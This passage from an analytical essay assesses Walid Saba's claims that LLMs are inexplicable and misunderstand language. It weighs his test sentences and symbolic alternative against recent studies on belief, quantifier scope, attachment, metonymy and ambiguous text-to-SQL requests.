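These results support a better version of Saba's complaint. The record of a network's steps is complete and exact but far too long to read, and researchers can summarize it in several incompatible ways. This is a serious practical problem today, but it does not amount to the impossibility proof that Saba offered, and better methods could reduce it.

### One weight for every word?

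Saba has another reason to doubt that LLMs contain anything worth explaining. He cites a remark by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that networks that work well are about as large as their training data. Saba takes this to mean roughly one weight per token. If that is no accident, he argues, LLMs are in effect memorizing all the ways words can be combined, which does not amount to having a theory of language.

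The ratio was about right for GPT-3 in 2020, which had 175 billion weights and learned from some 300 billion tokens, but it has not held since. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B, one of the seven that McCoy and colleagues tested, has 14.8 billion weights. Alibaba reported training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or more than 2,400 per weight. A weight usually takes up 16 bits, about as much as one uncompressed token, so the model can store at most a small fraction of its training text word for word. It has to rely on regularities to predict the rest.

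Inferring memorization from the number of weights is doubtful even at one weight per token. A model that memorized its entire training text would not have memorized every possible combination of words, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. This supports Saba's opponents only on the question of memorization, because it doesn't make the regularities in the model readable.

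### Explaining an entry that came from GPT-4

A symbolic model's individual entries would give it an advantage. If a program built by Saba's method separated couches from cars and computers, a reader could trace the distinction to the entries for "running" and "off" and change any entry they disagreed with. Changing one belief in an LLM without side effects is much harder.

But this explains only what follows from the entries. In Saba's demonstrations the entries came from GPT-4, and in the 2024 paper Saba describes his prompts as asking what an LLM has "learned". Someone who wants to know why "influential" is on the list for "book" can find out only that GPT-4 supplied it. By Saba's own argument, nobody can explain why GPT-4 did so, and the symbolic model, though readable, would depend on a model that can't be explained.

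This matters more for some entries than for others. Any speaker of English can check that "influential book" makes sense without knowing how GPT-4 came up with it, just as people use a dictionary without asking how its editors worked. But no reader can tell from experience whether the numerical weight of "handsome" for "boy" should be 0.93 or 0.85, and if the number came from an LLM, there is nothing to check it against.

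Taking the entries from a corpus, as Saba originally proposed, would largely solve this. The program could store each entry with the sentences it came from and calculate its weight from how often the phrase occurs. A reader who questioned "influential book" could then look up who had used the phrase. If an LLM's judgments filled the gaps in the corpus, the problem would return for those entries, so the program would at least need to mark them.

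## Would it understand sentences better than language models do?

Saba expects misunderstandings to keep LLMs out of critical work in finance, the courts and healthcare. In the September 2023 paper, he demonstrated the problem by giving an LLM short texts and asking questions about them. He chose kinds of sentence that linguists have long studied because interpreting them takes more than grammar.

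### The tests of 2023

The Madrid test concerns intension, the way an expression presents what it refers to. "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" refer to the same city, and Saba asked the model whether one could replace the other in "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain." The model agreed and produced the absurd sentence "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid." Saba argues that neural networks capture an expression's extension (what it refers to) but not its intension, because they deal only in numerical values.

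Another test involves copredication, the use of one word for things of different types at once. In the example, a wet newspaper falls off a table. The narrator calls it "my favorite newspaper", then says that "my favorite newspaper" has fired the editor. Saba asked the model whether the phrase about the wet newspaper could replace "my favorite newspaper" in the statement about the firing, and it answered yes. Saba objects that an organization, not a wet physical object, fired the editor.

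"Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" is ambiguous in quantifier scope, because it could describe the senators of one particular state or those of every key state. The model chose one state because of the word "a", while Saba says most speakers would think of several. The model also interpreted "A journalist from the BBC is always present in every civil war" as being about a single journalist, who would have to be in several countries at once.

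In "Put the book on the table in the briefcase," the difficulty is deciding what "in the briefcase" attaches to. The model attached it to the table, which would put the table inside the briefcase. Saba's reading, surely the right one, is that the book is on the table and should go into the briefcase. He says the model lacks knowledge of how books, tables and briefcases relate in the real world.

The last example is a metonymy, in which a speaker names one thing to refer to a related one. A waiter tells Rita that "the loud omelet wants another beer." When Saba asked the model who wanted the beer, it replied that the sentence seemed to contain an error, since omelets don't drink beer, and asked for more context. According to Saba, any competent speaker would understand that the waiter means a loud person eating an omelet.

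### Problems with the tests

Some of these mistakes are plain, especially the one about the briefcase, but each is a single answer to a single prompt. Saba gives no success rates and identifies the model only as "LLM" or "GPT". In the May 2023 paper, he acknowledged that the same prompt can produce slightly different answers, which is a good reason to run it many times and count the failures. Instead, he asserted that the failures could always be reproduced.

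He also didn't put the questions to people, who may disagree more than he assumes. For *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), 192 people gave 8,640 ratings of sentences that use one word in two senses. The ratings formed a continuum instead of dividing cleanly into acceptable and unacceptable. Linguists also find such cases hard to judge. *Advances in the Logical Representation of Lexical Semantics* (2013) marks "Liverpool is a large city and won the cup" as unacceptable but warns that such judgments are open to discussion. Saba uses a similar test sentence, in which the city of Barcelona celebrates after "it" beat Real Madrid.

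Some of Saba's verdicts are doubtful. For "the thoughtful gift she received from David", an LLM answered that the gift was thoughtful. Saba marked this wrong because David was the thoughtful one. But people often call gifts thoughtful, and Saba's method is supposed to collect exactly what people sensibly say. A program following it would record app(THOUGHTFUL, gift), which matches the LLM's answer. The program would need further knowledge to work out that the description concerns the giver.

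In the May 2024 paper, Saba reported that every LLM he tried still failed similar newspaper and Madrid examples. He said GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed best, but again gave no scores. He also added a belief test with a clearer answer. In it, Devon knows that all clients are students, and Olga is a client. The models concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student, which doesn't follow, because Devon may not know that she is a client.

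In July, Saba (2024) followed with a longer document, *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, which reports on six groups of tests and lists five more as under way, including scope and phrase attachment. The sections "LLMs Can Help Us Get There" and "Concluding Remarks" contain only the words "To be written." The document therefore doesn't revisit the senators or the briefcase.

The new verdicts have some of the old problems. Saba says that in "a brilliant acquisition" only the buyer can be brilliant, although people also speak of brilliant ideas and moves. He also says that if Mary tells her friends about Madrid, she has not told them about the capital of Spain, since she may not know that they are the same place. That is right if the sentence describes the city as Mary thinks of it (philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading). But if it only identifies the city she talked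 about (the *de re* reading), she did tell them about the capital. This distinction is among the five groups that Saba had not yet reported.

### The omelet, step by step

The May 2023 paper shows how a symbolic system would interpret "The loud omelet wants a beer." It uses the hierarchy of types that Saba's method is meant to discover:

1. WANT relates a person to an entity, which can be anything at all.
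2. The sentence supplies WANT(omelet, beer).
3. Beer fits, because it is a beverage and every beverage is an entity.
4. The omelet doesn't fit, because an omelet is not a kind of person.
5. The system therefore retrieves the most salient relation between a person and an omelet. An omelet is a food, and people eat food, so this is EAT(person, food).
6. The system supplies the missing person, giving EAT(person, omelet) ∧ WANT(person, beer), where ∧ means "and".
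7. "The loud omelet" becomes "the loud person eating the omelet".

This account is attractive because a reader who disagrees with the result can see which step produced it. The LLM also detected that omelets don't want beer, but only the symbolic system treats the mismatch as a sign that something is missing.

The problem is step 5, because Saba doesn't define salience. People eat omelets, but they also cook, order and carry them. The system could choose the most typical relation, but the right one depends on the situation. If one cook tells another that "the burnt omelet just quit," the omelet stands for whoever cooked it. "The corner table wants another beer" requires a different relation. A table isn't food, so EAT is unavailable, and the system would have to choose sitting at a table over buying, cleaning or building one.

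Other steps also need work. The rule in step 1 is too narrow because it leaves out animals. Given "The dog wants its dinner," the system would look for an unmentioned person, perhaps the owner, and conclude that the owner wants the dog's dinner. Widening the rule to include animals would fix this. In step 7, the system has to decide which words to transfer to the person. "Loud" should move, but in "The spicy omelet wants a beer," "spicy" should stay with the omelet. The system could use Saba's records to settle both cases, since they would show what each adjective applies to, but they wouldn't help with "cold," which applies to both people and omelets.

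Saba worked this example by hand. In the May 2023 paper, he left applying his dimensions of meaning to language understanding for future work, and in a paper a year later he described reasoning with the ontology as beyond its scope. He reports no program that can interpret a new sentence this way or pass the tests the LLMs failed. The LLMs' mistakes don't show that a symbolic model would do better.

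### Belief, scope, attachment and metonymy since 2025

Much of the research on these phenomena uses small or older models, and LLMs have changed a great deal since 2023. The research closest to Saba's tests of intension concerns belief, because what someone believes doesn't depend on what is true. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published a benchmark that includes the question "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but even capable LLMs answered "no" more often when X was false.

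Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested 10 open-weight models on 1,000 such statements, using 18 different expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

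The models often went wrong because they checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. The models can evidently separate belief from fact much better than their first answers suggest, which is evidence against a basic inability to do so. But even when told not to check facts, they got about a fifth of these very easy questions wrong. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models, which might do better.

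The evidence on scope is older and weaker. In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) compared people with seven small models, the largest with 7 billion weights. Given "Every child climbed a tree," people and most of the models preferred the reading with a different tree for each child. Given "A child climbed every tree," people preferred a single child, while the models tended towards a different child for each tree. That sentence has the same structure as Saba's about the BBC journalist, so the models leaned towards the kind of reading he wanted. But people did not prefer that reading here, so the models' preference may have been a general habit rather than common sense.

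A study of attachment in Turkish, or which noun a clause describes, supports Saba. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used sentences like "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong." Turkish grammar allows either person to be the one who ran away, but the model is the more likely one. Knowledge of what is plausible strongly influenced the choices of 86 native speakers, but its effect in three language models was weak, unstable or in the wrong direction. Karakaş compared the probabilities the language models assigned to different continuations and did not ask them what the sentences meant. The largest had 30.5 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the best current systems.

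Ghosh and Jiang (2025) studied metonymy in *ConMeC*. They collected 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had two people mark whether a given noun was metonymic, as in "The bus decided to skip our stop today." GPT-4o agreed with the final human labels 82.6% of the time, but a program that never detected metonymy would score about 71%, and GPT-4o found only 59.7% of the metonymies. BERT, a much smaller neural network from 2018, reached 86.6% after training on labeled examples, so neural networks can learn the task. However, detecting a metonymy is easier than explaining it. A model could recognize that the bus isn't meant literally without working out that the driver made the decision.

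### Turning questions into database queries

Saba regards translating a question into a database query as an objective test of understanding. Ambiguities like those he discusses arise in this task. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example "What activities does each gym offer?", which could mean the activities that all the gyms share or a separate list for each gym.

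Recent models translate well but often don't mention such ambiguities. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models (Sol and Luna). SQL is the standard language for database queries. One request was for the average rental price per day of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging their daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2. Dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50.

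All four models averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned the choice, but only Sonnet also supplied the other calculation. Xu and colleagues ran 204 tests of this kind, each with one open request and a specific request for each interpretation. The models could usually do either calculation when asked for it. But given the open request, they returned both in only 15–58% of the tests where they could do both.

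Businesses have reason to worry about this, since someone who doesn't read SQL would see a plausible number and never learn of the alternative. But the models mostly fail to report both interpretations rather than fail to understand them. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem without a stronger model. Their system first decides whether a request is ambiguous and then answers each interpretation separately. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests that received an answer for every interpretation by 29–63 percentage points. The tests included AMBROSIA, a benchmark with ambiguities of scope and attachment.

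The results also undermine Saba's view that the task leaves "zero degrees of freedom". BIRD, a widely used benchmark, accepts one answer per question, but about a tenth of its development questions have a different answer under another interpretation. On 79 questions where both interpretations were valid, counting either answer as correct raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. A query can be objectively right for one meaning of a question, but someone still has to decide which meaning the user intended.

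### "Always fail" and "science fiction"

Saba's claims go well beyond the mistakes he found. In the September 2023 paper he wrote that LLMs "will always fail" in some of these contexts, regardless of scale or the details of the network. For intension, he derives this from the premise that networks are purely extensional. But an LLM receives "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" as different strings of tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state, so the difference almost always remains after processing. The model may use that difference badly, but nothing in principle prevents it from doing better.

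He also says that LLMs merely follow statistically significant syntactic patterns. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested a similar claim with invented languages. They described the rules to several LLMs without giving examples of correct output, and chose rules that conflict with familiar patterns in ordinary text. Performance varied widely, but in all three families of tasks the models' output shifted in the direction the rules required. Some models produced translations that exactly matched a complex answer key, which is hard to explain as copying familiar word patterns.

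Others still deny that LLMs understand anything. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) imagines two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts, but whose languages happen to use the same words in the same order with the same probabilities. An LLM trained on one community's text could not identify which world the words were about. Nissani assumes this coincidence is possible without showing how it could arise. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't favor Saba's proposal, because the same ambiguity would affect a symbolic model built only from text.

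Saba's predictions about what LLMs could achieve have held up less well than his criticism of their language. In written answers from April 2024 on Northeastern University's page *What Are Large Language Models?*, he called the idea that LLMs could eventually contribute to scientific discovery "science fiction" and talk of an AI software engineer "silly". He wrote that AI could never devise a new solution to a new problem from scratch because that takes human intuition.

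On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

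This is both a scientific discovery and a new solution to a programming problem, so it contradicts both predictions. Saba allowed for an exception if people ever built machines with genuine creativity and intuition. But he expected that to require moving beyond neural networks to symbolic representations, and GPT-6.2 Astra is a neural network.
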